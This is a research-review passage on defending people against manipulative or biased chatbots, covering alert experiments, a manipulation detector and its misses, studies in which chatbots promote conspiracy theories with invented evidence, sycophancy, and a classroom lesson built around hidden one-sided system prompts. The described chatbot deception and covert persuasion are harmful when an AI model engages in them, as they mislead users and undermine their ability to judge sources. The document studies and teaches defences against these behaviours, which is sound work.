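Only the dismissable alert had a statistically clear effect. It worked most clearly in a choice between two real hotels, where the chatbot favoured the one with the lower rating and the higher price. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those with the alert. Participants could look up the ratings and prices, so they could check whether the hotel the chatbot favoured was any good, unlike the book shoppers in an earlier experiment. However, they didn't have to pay for the hotel or stay in it.

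The experiment does not establish that help during a conversation works better than help beforehand. People who read the briefing followed about 6 percentage points more of the suggestions than people with the dismissable alert, but with 30 people in each group, the margin of error for that difference is about 10 points. The briefing may have worked almost as well as the alert, and the study was too small to confirm that the briefing worked at all.

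Poonsiriwong and colleagues expected the alert that asked people to write a reply to work best, because stopping to think has reduced people's overreliance on AI in some other tasks. It did no better than the simpler alert, and possibly worse. One explanation they offer is that writing a reply takes up attention people need to examine the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention.

The alerts did not make people better at reporting manipulation. Participants could flag any suspicious message, yet 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. People who had just seen the dog bark may have thought they didn't need to flag the same message. But people with the dismissable alert also rated the amount of manipulation no higher afterwards. They followed fewer suggestions but did not seem more aware of the tactics, which suggests that the alert worked as a prompt and taught them little.

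### What a detector can miss

AI Watchdog's software agreed with the experiment's script on about 80% of the chatbot's replies. In the group with the dismissable alert, it missed on average 1.3 of the ten planned manipulations and raised 4.1 alarms on the 18 replies meant to be harmless. These alarms made up roughly a third of its total. Human coders found manipulation in only about 2% of such replies, so most of these alarms were probably false.

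Software did much better here than in the DISARM project, probably because the manipulation was more obvious, such as describing one hotel as a gem and the other in a single flat sentence. Two human coders also agreed far more closely on whether a reply was manipulative, with a kappa of 0.78. Subtler tactics were hard to identify even for the researchers who had studied them.

A biased chatbot can be even harder to catch. It may use largely the same techniques as a neutral one, as Fisher and colleagues' slanted versions did, and the one-sided reply about rent control contained no suspicious phrase for software to highlight. A useful aid would have to compare the reply with a fuller account of the subject and point out what is missing, which neither of these aids does.

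Poonsiriwong and colleagues also argue that the aid should be independent of the chatbot's provider, which may profit from the manipulation. But an independent aid has to process every message, including private ones. They chose a model with openly available weights so that a future version could run on the user's own device, although their prototype ran on a computer they controlled. They also point out that an aid that changes people's decisions without making them more aware is itself steering them, and that someone could misuse it.

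### Would people cope without the help?

The experiments differ in what they can show about a skill that people keep and use on their own.

| Experiment | Source of the persuasion | When the persuasion came | Aid present during it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, lesson | Chatbot | Minutes later | No |
| Szabó and colleagues, practice debate | Essay | Immediately afterwards | No |
| Linegar and colleagues, prebunking | News articles | Immediately afterwards | No |
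| Poonsiriwong and colleagues, briefing | Chatbot | Immediately afterwards | No |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues, alerts | Chatbot | At the same time | Yes |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, alerts | Chatbot | At the same time | Yes |

None of these studies tested people against a persuasive chatbot even a day after the help had ended. LLMimic comes closest to showing an unaided skill, since people had to resist the chatbot by themselves, but they did so only a few minutes after the help ended. Linegar and colleagues found effects that lasted for weeks, but in the second survey they measured whether people still doubted the same rumours, without exposing people to a new attack. Research on older kinds of inoculation suggests that protection would fade without reminders.

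DISARM's effect is the largest but the least informative about skill, because users had its help throughout. An aid that labels manipulation may protect users without teaching them to recognize it themselves. Users might learn the tactics by seeing them named in their own conversations, which is more vivid than an example in a lesson. Or they might rely on the labels and assume that any reply without one is safe.

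An experiment could test whether people learn from the aid or come to depend on it. Researchers would randomly assign people to use a chatbot with or without the aid for two weeks, then switch the aid off. A week later, both groups would discuss a new topic with a biased chatbot. Learning would show up as a smaller shift in views among people who had used the aid than among the others, and dependence as a larger one.

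Such an experiment would need to be larger than the original. If a third of DISARM's 12-point benefit remained, and individual changes varied as much as in that study, with a standard deviation of about 24 points, researchers would need roughly 560 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point benefit. Adding a group that took a lesson such as LLMimic would show whether people learn more from two weeks of labelled examples than from 15 minutes of explanation.

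## Resisting bias without rejecting good information

The same chatbot can persuade people to adopt a false belief or to give one up. Training that makes people harder to persuade may weaken both effects. If chatbots mostly persuade people of accurate claims, such training could leave people worse informed.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false, so arguing for a theory usually meant misleading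 the participant.

The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. The chatbot was allowed to invent evidence in the first two, but in the third the researchers told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
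| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

When the chatbot was allowed to lie, it was about as persuasive arguing for a theory as against it. Arguing for the truth worked better only in producing large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

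People also thought more highly of the misleading chatbot. In the first experiment, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the misleading conversations and by 0.37 after the accurate ones. Participants rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative, and considered the two chatbots about equally unbiased. The difference in trust was borderline in the second experiment. The difference may have arisen because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the accurate chatbot had to contradict them. People who rely on their own trust to tell good chatbots from bad ones may therefore choose wrongly.

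After each misleading conversation, the researchers told participants that the chatbot might have used false information. A second chatbot then rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. This is encouraging, but the correction came immediately and with a full transcript of the deception, which few real users would get. The correction also worked only because people listened to another chatbot, so someone who had learned to distrust all chatbots might have kept the false belief.

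### Making the chatbot more accurate

The instruction to be accurate weakened the misleading chatbot in two ways. In 14.8% of its conversations, it did not argue for the theory and often argued against it. Those conversations lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, it was about a third less persuasive than the standard version.

The chatbot could still mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Even in the first two experiments, the quarter of misleading conversations whose claims were most accurate raised belief by about 11 points.

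The fourth experiment compared newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote the theory. Given the same instruction, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory and lowered belief by 14 points. A developer can therefore make a chatbot much worse at misleading people without making it worse at correcting them. But a company that wants its chatbot to mislead has no reason to do this, so users may still need some protection of their own.

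Lowering users' trust is a much cruder method. When Costello and colleagues combined the four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their views more, in both directions. This is a correlation, but if trust causes the difference, a course that reduces trust would make people less receptive to true arguments as well as false ones.

### What blanket distrust would cost

Popular chatbots are often a good source of corrections. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. In July 2026, the researchers asked six chatbots with internet access two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled,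 all six chatbots pointed out the mistake.

On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. To count, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. The chatbots also left false stories unchallenged less often than search engines, which were counted as doing so when every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. Someone who avoided chatbots and searched the web instead would have been more likely to find only the false version. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the search engines.

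Some doubt was still useful. When the researchers asked about a fake report attributed to a French magazine, Meta AI presented it as real and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it lacked official confirmation. The test was small, however, and Google objected that the test questions were unlike normal use and that many of the "failed" answers gave helpful context. The researchers also checked only whether answers repeated known falsehoods, not whether they were one-sided, which is the main problem with biased chatbots.

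A randomized experiment gives a better idea of what people learn from chatbots. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in Britain research topics such as immigration and climate change with a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less. The researchers found no difference in how much the groups learned, though they could not rule out a small one. The chatbot users took 18 minutes on average, about two minutes less than the search engine users.

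In a separate experiment, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction detectably changed how much people learned. A slanted chatbot can apparently still teach people facts, so those who refuse to listen to one may miss facts they would otherwise have learned.

### When a warning does more harm than good

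A simple calculation shows when general resistance is worth its cost. Suppose that a share *p* of persuasive conversations mislead people and the rest move them towards accurate views. Each conversation shifts people's views by *s* points, and a warning removes the same fraction *r* of every shift. On average, the warning prevents *prs* points of misleading persuasion per conversation and loses (1 − *p*)*rs* points of accurate persuasion. The net gain is

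*prs* − (1 − *p*)*rs* = *rs*(2*p* − 1).

This is positive only if *p* is more than one half. For example, suppose 20 of 100 conversations mislead people, each conversation shifts views by 10 points, and a warning halves every shift. The warning prevents 100 points of misleading persuasion but also 400 points of accurate persuasion. A stronger warning would increase the net loss.

The result changes if people resist misleading conversations more than accurate ones. If a lesson removes a fraction *r*ₘ of the misleading shifts and *r*ₐ of the accurate ones, it does more good than harm when

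*p* > *r*ₐ ÷ (*r*ₘ + *r*ₐ).

| Reduction in misleading persuasion | Reduction in accurate persuasion | Share of conversations that must mislead for a net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | More than 50% |
| 40% | 20% | More than 33% |
| 40% | 10% | More than 20% |
| 20% | 2% | More than 9% |

If 15% of conversations were misleading, only the lesson in the last row would help, even though it blocks half as much misleading persuasion as the others. Researchers who rank lessons by how much they reduce persuasion would rank it lowest.

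When the researchers told GPT-4o to be accurate, its arguments against conspiracy theories shifted beliefs by 11.0 points and its arguments for them by only 4.6. With shifts of those sizes, a warning that reduced both by the same percentage would do net good only if more than about 70% of conversations were misleading. Better safeguards in chatbots therefore make general suspicion harder to justify. But a false belief about a medicine may do more harm than a true one does good. If accurate and misleading conversations shifted beliefs equally, but each misleading shift did three times as much harm as an accurate one did good, the threshold would fall from 50% to 25%.

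In *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) made a similar calculation for news. They assumed that 5% of the news people see is misinformation, and that people accept 30% of the misinformation and 60% of the reliable news. With these figures, the misinformation people accept makes up 1.5% of all the news they see. A drop in acceptance of reliable news from 60% to about 58.4% would cancel the benefit of people accepting no misinformation at all.

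The calculation leaves out the possibility that a few falsehoods do enormous damage. Acerbi and colleagues reply that reliable information could counter each falsehood, so accepting that information would be as valuable as rejecting the falsehood. This argument is convincing only if people see the correction before the damage is done.

Nobody knows the value of *p* for chatbots. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and work with documents make up 89.5% of what users ask for in political conversations. Few people seem to go to a chatbot for a political argument, but a request for information can still produce a slanted answer. The value of *p* also depends on which conversations one counts. It is probably well below one half across all factual answers from popular chatbots, but could be much higher among chatbots secretly instructed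 to persuade. A notice may therefore help on one campaign's chatbot even if putting it on every chatbot would do harm.

### What earlier experiments measured

None of the experiments on warnings and lessons provides both reductions needed for the calculation. Orchinik and Rand found that a four-sentence warning roughly halved a chatbot's influence but changed people's general trust in AI little. They suggest that future research test how such warnings affect persuasion for good purposes.

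Measuring general trust in AI is a poor substitute for that test, because people can evidently reject a good deal of accurate information while their stated trust hardly changes. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, a chatbot truthfully corrected mistaken beliefs. A strong partisan warning made it 28% less persuasive but barely lowered trust in AI chatbots.

A loss of 28% is hard to offset. Even if the warning blocked every misleading argument, it would do net good only when more than about 22% of conversations were misleading (0.28 ÷ 1.28). The experiment had no misleading chatbot, so the warning's effect on misleading arguments is unknown.

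Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested an intermediate case, a chatbot whose claims were almost all accurate but which argued for only one side. Some of the resistance they recorded was probably a sensible response to one-sidedness, but some may have led participants to reject useful information. The study had no balanced chatbot for comparison, so its results can't separate the two.

The role-playing lesson LLMimic came closer because Fan and colleagues tested it against both a charity appeal and a malicious request for money. In each case, a slightly smaller share of people agreed to pay if they had taken the lesson, so the researchers acknowledge that it may build general resistance. But the amounts suggest some discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the lesson promised more on average to the charity ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the malicious chatbot ($43.18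 against $60.82).

Averages among only those who agreed to pay can mislead, because the lesson also affected who agreed. When refusals are counted as zero, the average promised to the charity was about $47 without the lesson and $50 with it, while the average promised to the malicious chatbot fell from about $20 to $11. A lesson that teaches discernment should produce this pattern. However, no real money was at stake, and only about a dozen people in each group agreed to pay the malicious chatbot.

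### The missing experiment

To measure discernment directly, researchers would need to randomly assign people twice, first to training or an unrelated lesson, then to an accurate or a misleading chatbot. A short search for such an experiment found only two partial examples.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people earned money for correct answers on a ten-question quiz while a language model or another person tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. The experiment included both truthful and misleading persuasion, but it did not test training.

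*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested ways to help people use a language model that gave both good and bad advice. On law-school admission questions, highlighting the parts the model was uncertain about helped people reject bad advice, but they also seemed to follow good advice less. A permanent disclaimer worked better on those questions. In another task, no method clearly helped. The bad advice came from the model's mistakes rather than an attempt to persuade, so people who do well in this test might still follow a chatbot that argues skilfully for one side.

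The full experiment could borrow the method used with conspiracy theories, since people who start out unsure can move in either direction. Suppose each chatbot shifts untrained people by 12 points, and training reduces the misleading shift by 6 points and the accurate one by 2. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need roughly 800 people in each of the four groups, or about 3,100 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between those two reductions. That is fewer than Costello and colleagues recruited across their four experiments.

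To be relevant to biased chatbots, the experiment should also include a chatbot that makes only true statements but leaves out one side. Unlike quiz questions, many political questions have no correct answer to measure people's views against. Researchers could instead test whether people can give the main arguments on both sides afterwards, or whether their views end up close to those of people who read a balanced overview.

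Researchers should also test people later without a chatbot. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in misinformation but built no lasting skill in recognizing it. People who accept a chatbot's accurate corrections may still be unable to judge the next claim on their own.

### Accurate persuasion with a hidden aim

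The calculation counts every loss of accurate persuasion as a harm, which some people would dispute. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr draw on earlier work that finds covert influence objectionable because it conceals its purpose. On this view, people have an interest both in holding accurate beliefs and in deciding for themselves how much weight to give a source. A chatbot that hides its aim interferes with that decision even if everything it tells them is true.

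Suppose a health department secretly instructs a chatbot to persuade parents to vaccinate their children. The chatbot's claims are accurate, and it describes the risks fairly. A parent who learns of the instruction finds the chatbot less convincing and puts off the decision. This counts as a loss in the calculation. A defender of autonomy would reply that the parent was entitled to know about the instruction, and that the department had no right to the extra influence it gained through secrecy.

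This reply is persuasive about the department's conduct, but the child may catch the disease and infect others. Respect for the parent's autonomy does not remove those risks, and it implies that the department should reveal its aim and accept that it will persuade fewer parents. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a similar difficulty for governments that want to use chatbots to inform the public, because people who learned of their chatbot's aim also judged the campaign behind it more harshly.

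The argument from autonomy is strongest for true and specific disclosures, which give people a fact they need to judge the source. It gives much less support to encouraging general suspicion, since there is nothing to disclose about a balanced chatbot with no hidden aim. It counts against warnings like those of DiGiuseppe and Robison, which told Republicans and Democrats opposite things about the same chatbot. Those warnings also influenced people by controlling what they knew about a source.

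Disclosure may also do less harm than the experiments suggest. A parent who stops relying on the chatbot can still ask a doctor and reach the same conclusion for reasons they have checked. Researchers could test this by giving people an independent source after the disclosure and measuring their beliefs again.

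## What an AI-specific programme would teach

The parent who learns of the health department's instruction finds out about only that chatbot. Users of a biased chatbot will rarely get such a disclosure, so a public programme has to teach lessons that apply to any chatbot. It should also leave people willing to accept a good answer.

### Three kinds of knowledge

Long and Magerko (2020), in *What is AI Literacy?*, define AI literacy as the competencies people need to evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool online, at home and at work. They drew up 17 competencies, ranging from recognizing AI to knowing what sensors do, after an exploratory review of 150 documents. People can acquire these competencies without writing code. Long and Magerko offered the list as a starting point for further research, not as a tested curriculum.

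Three kinds of knowledge are relevant to biased chatbots, and a person can have one without the others.

- **How models work.** A language model can produce fluent sentences that are false, and its training can leave it with a slant that nobody intended.
- **Who controls and instructs them.** One company may train a model, a second may deploy it with a system prompt, and a third may pay to have its products recommended.
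- **How influence unfolds in dialogue.** A chatbot can concede a point and move to another argument, agree with its user, or supply more claims than anyone could check.

Long and Magerko found that most research on AI education was about how AI works. Their list of competencies also covers human control over AI, since one competency is recognizing that people program AI systems, choose the models and fine-tune them. They cite research in which students were often surprised that machine learning required human decisions. No competency is specifically about how AI can influence people in conversation, understandably, since the list was published two years before ChatGPT.

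The evidence gives some reason to start with who controls a chatbot and what they can instruct it to do. Orchinik and Rand's successful warning was mostly about such instructions. The longer LLMimic lesson raised people's self-rated AI literacy, but that gain did not explain why they resisted persuasion. A programmer who can explain how a model predicts the next word may never wonder who wrote the instructions for a bank's chatbot, while a shop assistant who has worked on commission may think of it immediately.

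Users still need to know a little about how models work. Otherwise, they may assume that someone planned every slant, or believe a chatbot that denies having a hidden aim. People who think AI is intelligent in the way humans are are more likely to treat its outputs as objective and to assume that humans can't govern its use, according to *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), FrameWorks Institute's guide for people who explain AI to the public.

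### What the school frameworks contain

The European Commission and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs international school tests, launched the final version of their AI literacy framework on 18 June 2026. More than 2,000 people had commented on a draft, according to the framework's website. The framework is a non-binding reference for primary and secondary schools.

*Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), from the OECD and European Union, contains 19 competences in four groups, each with classroom examples. In one example, students look at screenshots of chatbots and apps to work out when the software may be designed to persuade them. They discuss with a teacher how "overly-agreeable responses" might keep people using a product. The exercise covers sycophancy and persuasion, but mainly as ways to hold a user's attention, and because it uses screenshots, students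 cannot see how a chatbot would respond to their objections.

Other activities come close to the subject of hidden instructions, although the competences and classroom examples do not mention system prompts. Advanced students analyse how companies and institutions may deploy AI "to serve particular interests", but the example is misinformation on social media. In another activity, students compare a chatbot's answers to two versions of a prompt. The aim is to get better feedback on their own work, but they could also learn how much an instruction changes a reply. A teacher would only have to add that someone else may already have given the chatbot instructions.

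Students also compare several AI-generated interpretations of a historical event with trusted sources and argue for the one they would put in a report. This could be a good way to teach them to spot one-sided selection of facts, since two accounts of a strike can both be accurate and still leave readers with different opinions. But the OECD and the European Union describe the exercise as a way to verify accuracy, so a class that found no errors might stop there.

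The OECD also plans to test media and AI literacy in 2029 as part of PISA, its international assessment of 15-year-olds. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first draft of what the test will cover. The expert group behind it includes Renee Hobbs, who studied the 11th-graders' year of media-literacy lessons, and Jon Roozenbeek, who helped make the inoculation videos. Under the draft, students should consider who benefits from a message and which perspectives are missing, and read laterally. The draft also cites inoculation research on manipulation tactics, including the omission of key facts.

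The test's designers will build tasks around five purposes, including persuasion, and chatbots are among the tools they may use. The draft warns that AI-generated text can have an undisclosed intent, but its competence definitions and sample tasks do not mention system prompts or sycophancy. One proposed questionnaire measure is especially relevant to biased chatbots because it concerns people's tendency to believe misleading statements that are not explicitly false.

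Vargas-Madriz and colleagues will revise the draft, and they describe its achievement levels as preliminary until after a pilot study and a field trial. PISA is a test rather than a course, but it could influence what schools teach because governments pay attention to the results.

In 2024 UNESCO, the UN education agency, published two non-binding AI competency frameworks, one for students and one for teachers. The student framework has four headings: a human-centred mindset, the ethics of AI, techniques and applications, and system design. Hidden instructions, one-sided selection, sycophancy and persuasion in dialogue do not appear among these headings. A teacher could cover these topics under ethics, but would have to choose to do so.

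### The duty in Article 4

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act is the only one of these texts with legal force. From February 2025, it required organisations that provide or deploy AI to take measures to ensure a "sufficient" level of AI literacy among their staff and others operating AI systems on their behalf. An amendment changed this duty on 27 July 2026, and organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy in the same group of people (Interface, *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, 2026). They need not guarantee any particular level for any individual (current text, reproduced in Eduverse, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*).

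The EU AI Act's definition of AI literacy includes the people an AI system affects, but the duty to train does not extend to them. If an insurance company puts a chatbot on its website, Article 4 requires it to train the employees who run the chatbot, but not the visitors who ask which policy to buy.

The law also does not list what staff must learn. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, guidance that predates the amendment, says that a company's employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements should learn about specific risks, and gives hallucination as its example. A company could follow this advice without mentioning persuasion.

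| Topic | AI literacy framework for schools | PISA 2029 draft | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | Partly: companies may deploy AI to serve their own interests | Partly: AI-generated text may have an undisclosed intent | Not specified |
| One-sided selection | Partly: students compare accounts, but mainly for accuracy | Yes: omitted facts and missing perspectives | Not specified |
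| Sycophancy | Yes, as a way to keep people using a product | Not in the competence definitions or sample tasks | Not specified |
| Persuasion in dialogue | Partly: students examine screenshots of chatbots | Partly: persuasion tasks and chatbots both feature | Not specified |

The amended law gives European officials a chance to fill this gap, because a board of national representatives must now adopt recommendations on AI literacy, including common objectives. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), the school framework is one of the reference points for the recommendations. The board could recommend that staff learn how hidden instructions can influence customers. But its recommendations would support the existing duty towards staff without extending it to the public.

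### Candidate lesson content

A programme could build on habits people may already know from media literacy. The table lists five candidate lessons. "Direct" support means an experiment gave people the content and measured how much a persuasive chatbot then influenced them. "Indirect" support comes from related tasks or from evidence about how chatbots persuade. "Absent" means no known experiment has tested whether teaching the lesson protects people, even if the problem is well established.

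| What users would learn | Older habit it extends | Support for teaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone may have given the chatbot hidden instructions and a motive | Asking who made a message and why | Direct, for short warnings just before a conversation |
| A reply can mislead by selection without a false statement | Asking what a message leaves out | Direct, but only as one part of Orchinik and Rand's warning |
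| A chatbot's agreement is almost no evidence that the user is right | Being wary of flattery and of sources that confirm one's opinions | Absent |
| A long list of claims is still a selection | Asking which facts a writer chose, and how many separate reasons they give | Indirect: the number of claims predicts persuasion |
| Important questions need checking outside the chat | Lateral reading | Indirect: it helps people judge websites and headlines |

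The direct evidence for the first two rows comes from tests of a few sentences of text, not a lesson, and researchers have not tested the part about selection on its own. It would still be reasonable to teach this material first, because it takes little time to explain and the later lessons depend on it.

The row on agreement has the weakest support. In the older guessing-game study, a computer's praise affected even people who knew it was meaningless. A teacher should therefore spend more time showing students sycophancy than explaining it, for example by having two of them describe the same quarrel to a chatbot from opposite sides.

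To check a chatbot's answer outside the chat, students would have to change the older habit of looking up the source. Like the tenant who asked about rent control, they would have to look up the subject instead.

### A lesson on school starting times

Suppose a class of 15-year-olds discusses whether their school should start an hour later. The lesson takes one class period, with a shorter session a week afterwards.

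Students first write down their opinion on a scale from 0 to 10, with their reasons. In pairs, they then write an instruction telling a chatbot to answer questions about starting times with true statements only, favour the present timetable and not reveal that it is taking a side. This step supplies the **threat**, because students discover that a few lines of hidden text can determine what a chatbot tells its users. The exercise resembles Long and Magerko's suggestion to put learners "in the agent's shoes", except that here students take the deployer's place.

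Each pair now asks the chatbot an ordinary question, such as what would happen if school started later. It might answer that buses would get caught in morning traffic, parents who start work early would need childcare, and sports practice would finish after dark in winter. This answer is the **weakened dose** because its arguments may be persuasive, but the students wrote the instruction themselves and know which side it favours, so it is unlikely to catch them off guard.

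The **refutation** is the longest part. Students list everyone the change would affect and check who is missing from the answer. They may find a lot about drivers, parents and coaches but nothing about students' sleep. Then they read an independent overview of the research and learn that teenagers tend to fall asleep later than younger children and that later school starts can give them more sleep. They mark each missing point as important or unimportant. Finally, they write the missing half of the answer.

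In McGuire's terms, this is an active defence because students produce the refutation themselves. It differs from his method because the chatbot's claims about buses and childcare may be correct. Students therefore refute the impression that these are the only considerations, rather than the claims themselves. The exercise has not failed if some students still prefer the present timetable at the end.

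The teacher should also have students bring up sleep with the chatbot. If it concedes the point but replies that students would stay up later, the class can see it give a new reason for the same conclusion.

A week later, the class discusses a new topic, such as whether shops should sell energy drinks to people under 16. Half the students use a chatbot instructed to favour one side, and the other half use one instructed to cover both. Neither chatbot is labelled. Students record their opinion before and after, say whether they think the chatbot was one-sided, and name anything it left out. The teacher then reveals the instructions, and the students who had the slanted version look at how far their opinions moved. This session is the **booster**, which refreshes students' memory of the lesson and gives them more practice.

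The balanced chatbot helps show whether students have learned to recognise bias or have only become more suspicious of chatbots. Suppose 14 students use each version, and 10 of the students using the slanted version call it one-sided. If 4 of the students using the balanced version also call it one-sided, d′ is about 1.13, a fairly good sign of discernment. If 9 do, d′ is only 0.20, and the lesson has mostly produced suspicion. One class is too small to establish either result, but a trial with many classes could count responses in the same way. It would also need classes that had not taken the lesson, because some students would notice the slant without training.

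Teachers would have to handle the deception carefully. They could tell students and parents at the start of the course that some exercises will involve a hidden slant, without saying which ones. The notice alone may make students more alert, so a trial should give it to the comparison classes too.

No known experiment has tested such a lesson. The most doubtful step is the move from the first session to the second, because students who wrote the instruction know what to look for, whereas a week later they have to think to look for a slant and find it themselves. One lesson may not be enough for that, since the successful media-literacy course in Bihar was several times longer.

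### Models change, and most users have left school

Any programme about AI dates quickly. In 2020, Long and Magerko wrote that humans were still better at most tasks requiring social interaction. A course that repeated this today would leave people unprepared for chatbots that can out-persuade champion debaters and professional canvassers. Clues in a chatbot's writing also go out of date. A student who learns that promoted products get longer descriptions will miss the promotion when a chatbot has been instructed to keep all its descriptions the same length.

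To avoid becoming outdated quickly, the programme should teach what changes slowly. In five years, deployers will probably still be able to give models private instructions, and a true statement will still be able to mislead by leaving something out. The sample lesson depends on these facts rather than on any particular product. Teachers would still have to test the lesson beforehand, because a newer model might refuse the one-sided instruction or reveal it. They could keep printed chatbot answers in reserve, which would also help schools with too few devices, a problem that Vargas-Madriz and colleagues mention along with teachers' lack of preparation. However, students using printed answers would miss the practice with follow-up arguments.

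School programmes do not reach most voters. The European framework is for schoolchildren, PISA tests 15-year-olds, and Article 4 applies to people who work with AI. None of the three covers a retired person who asks a chatbot about pensions.

AI courses for adults are usually voluntary. Interface reports that Elements of AI, a free Finnish course launched in 2018, has had more than two million enrolments worldwide, though this figure does not measure how many people completed it. Interface also reports that Britain aims to train 10 million workers in AI by 2030 with partners including Google, Microsoft and IBM, and finds that corporate training often prioritises productivity and tool use. Companies that sell chatbots may have little reason to fund lessons on how chatbots can steer their users.

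Adults could get a shorter version. Employers could cover hidden instructions and one-sided selection in the training they already have to provide under Article 4. Libraries could run the starting-times exercise with a local issue. Students could also try it at home with their parents, since the parents of trained students in Bihar also became better at judging health stories. A brief warning at the start of a chat would still probably reach more people than any course.

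It would also be hard to tell whether such programmes worked. Interface cites a 2024 review of AI literacy tests, which found that few had been checked for more than basic validity and none had been checked across cultures. Interface therefore advises against AI literacy certificates for now, since they could encourage untested courses and turn training into a box-ticking exercise. A certificate would be especially unhelpful here if it made people confident that no chatbot could influence them.

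### Who should be responsible

A critic could object that these programmes make users responsible for a problem that deployers create. Suppose the insurance company instructs its chatbot to favour its most profitable policy. The company could disclose this in one sentence. If it doesn't, every customer has to suspect a hidden aim, work out what the chatbot left out and find it elsewhere. People with little time or education would probably do this least well. The company might also say that customers who had taken a course should have known better.

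One reply is that good lessons draw attention to the deployer. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that describing AI in human terms can hide the role of the people and institutions that design, configure and deploy it. Students who have written a hidden instruction for a chatbot know that people choose what such instructions say. Knowing this may also increase their support for penalties, as disclosure did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

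Another reply is that users would need some protection even under much stricter laws, because some deployers would ignore disclosure rules, and when a slant comes from training, deployers have nothing to disclose.

These replies justify teaching people about biased chatbots, but not as a replacement for regulating deployers. Current European law would let the insurance company train its staff under Article 4 and tell customers that they are talking with an AI, as Article 50 requires, without revealing which policy the chatbot favours. Well-trained staff might even write a subtler instruction for the chatbot. The objection is therefore sound against a government that offers lessons as a substitute for disclosure.

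A programme can teach this dispute. The AI literacy recommendations of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, cover people's participation in decisions about how societies develop, use and govern AI. After the exercise on energy drinks, students could write the notice they would have wanted to see before the conversation, then discuss who should have to display it and who should check that it is true.
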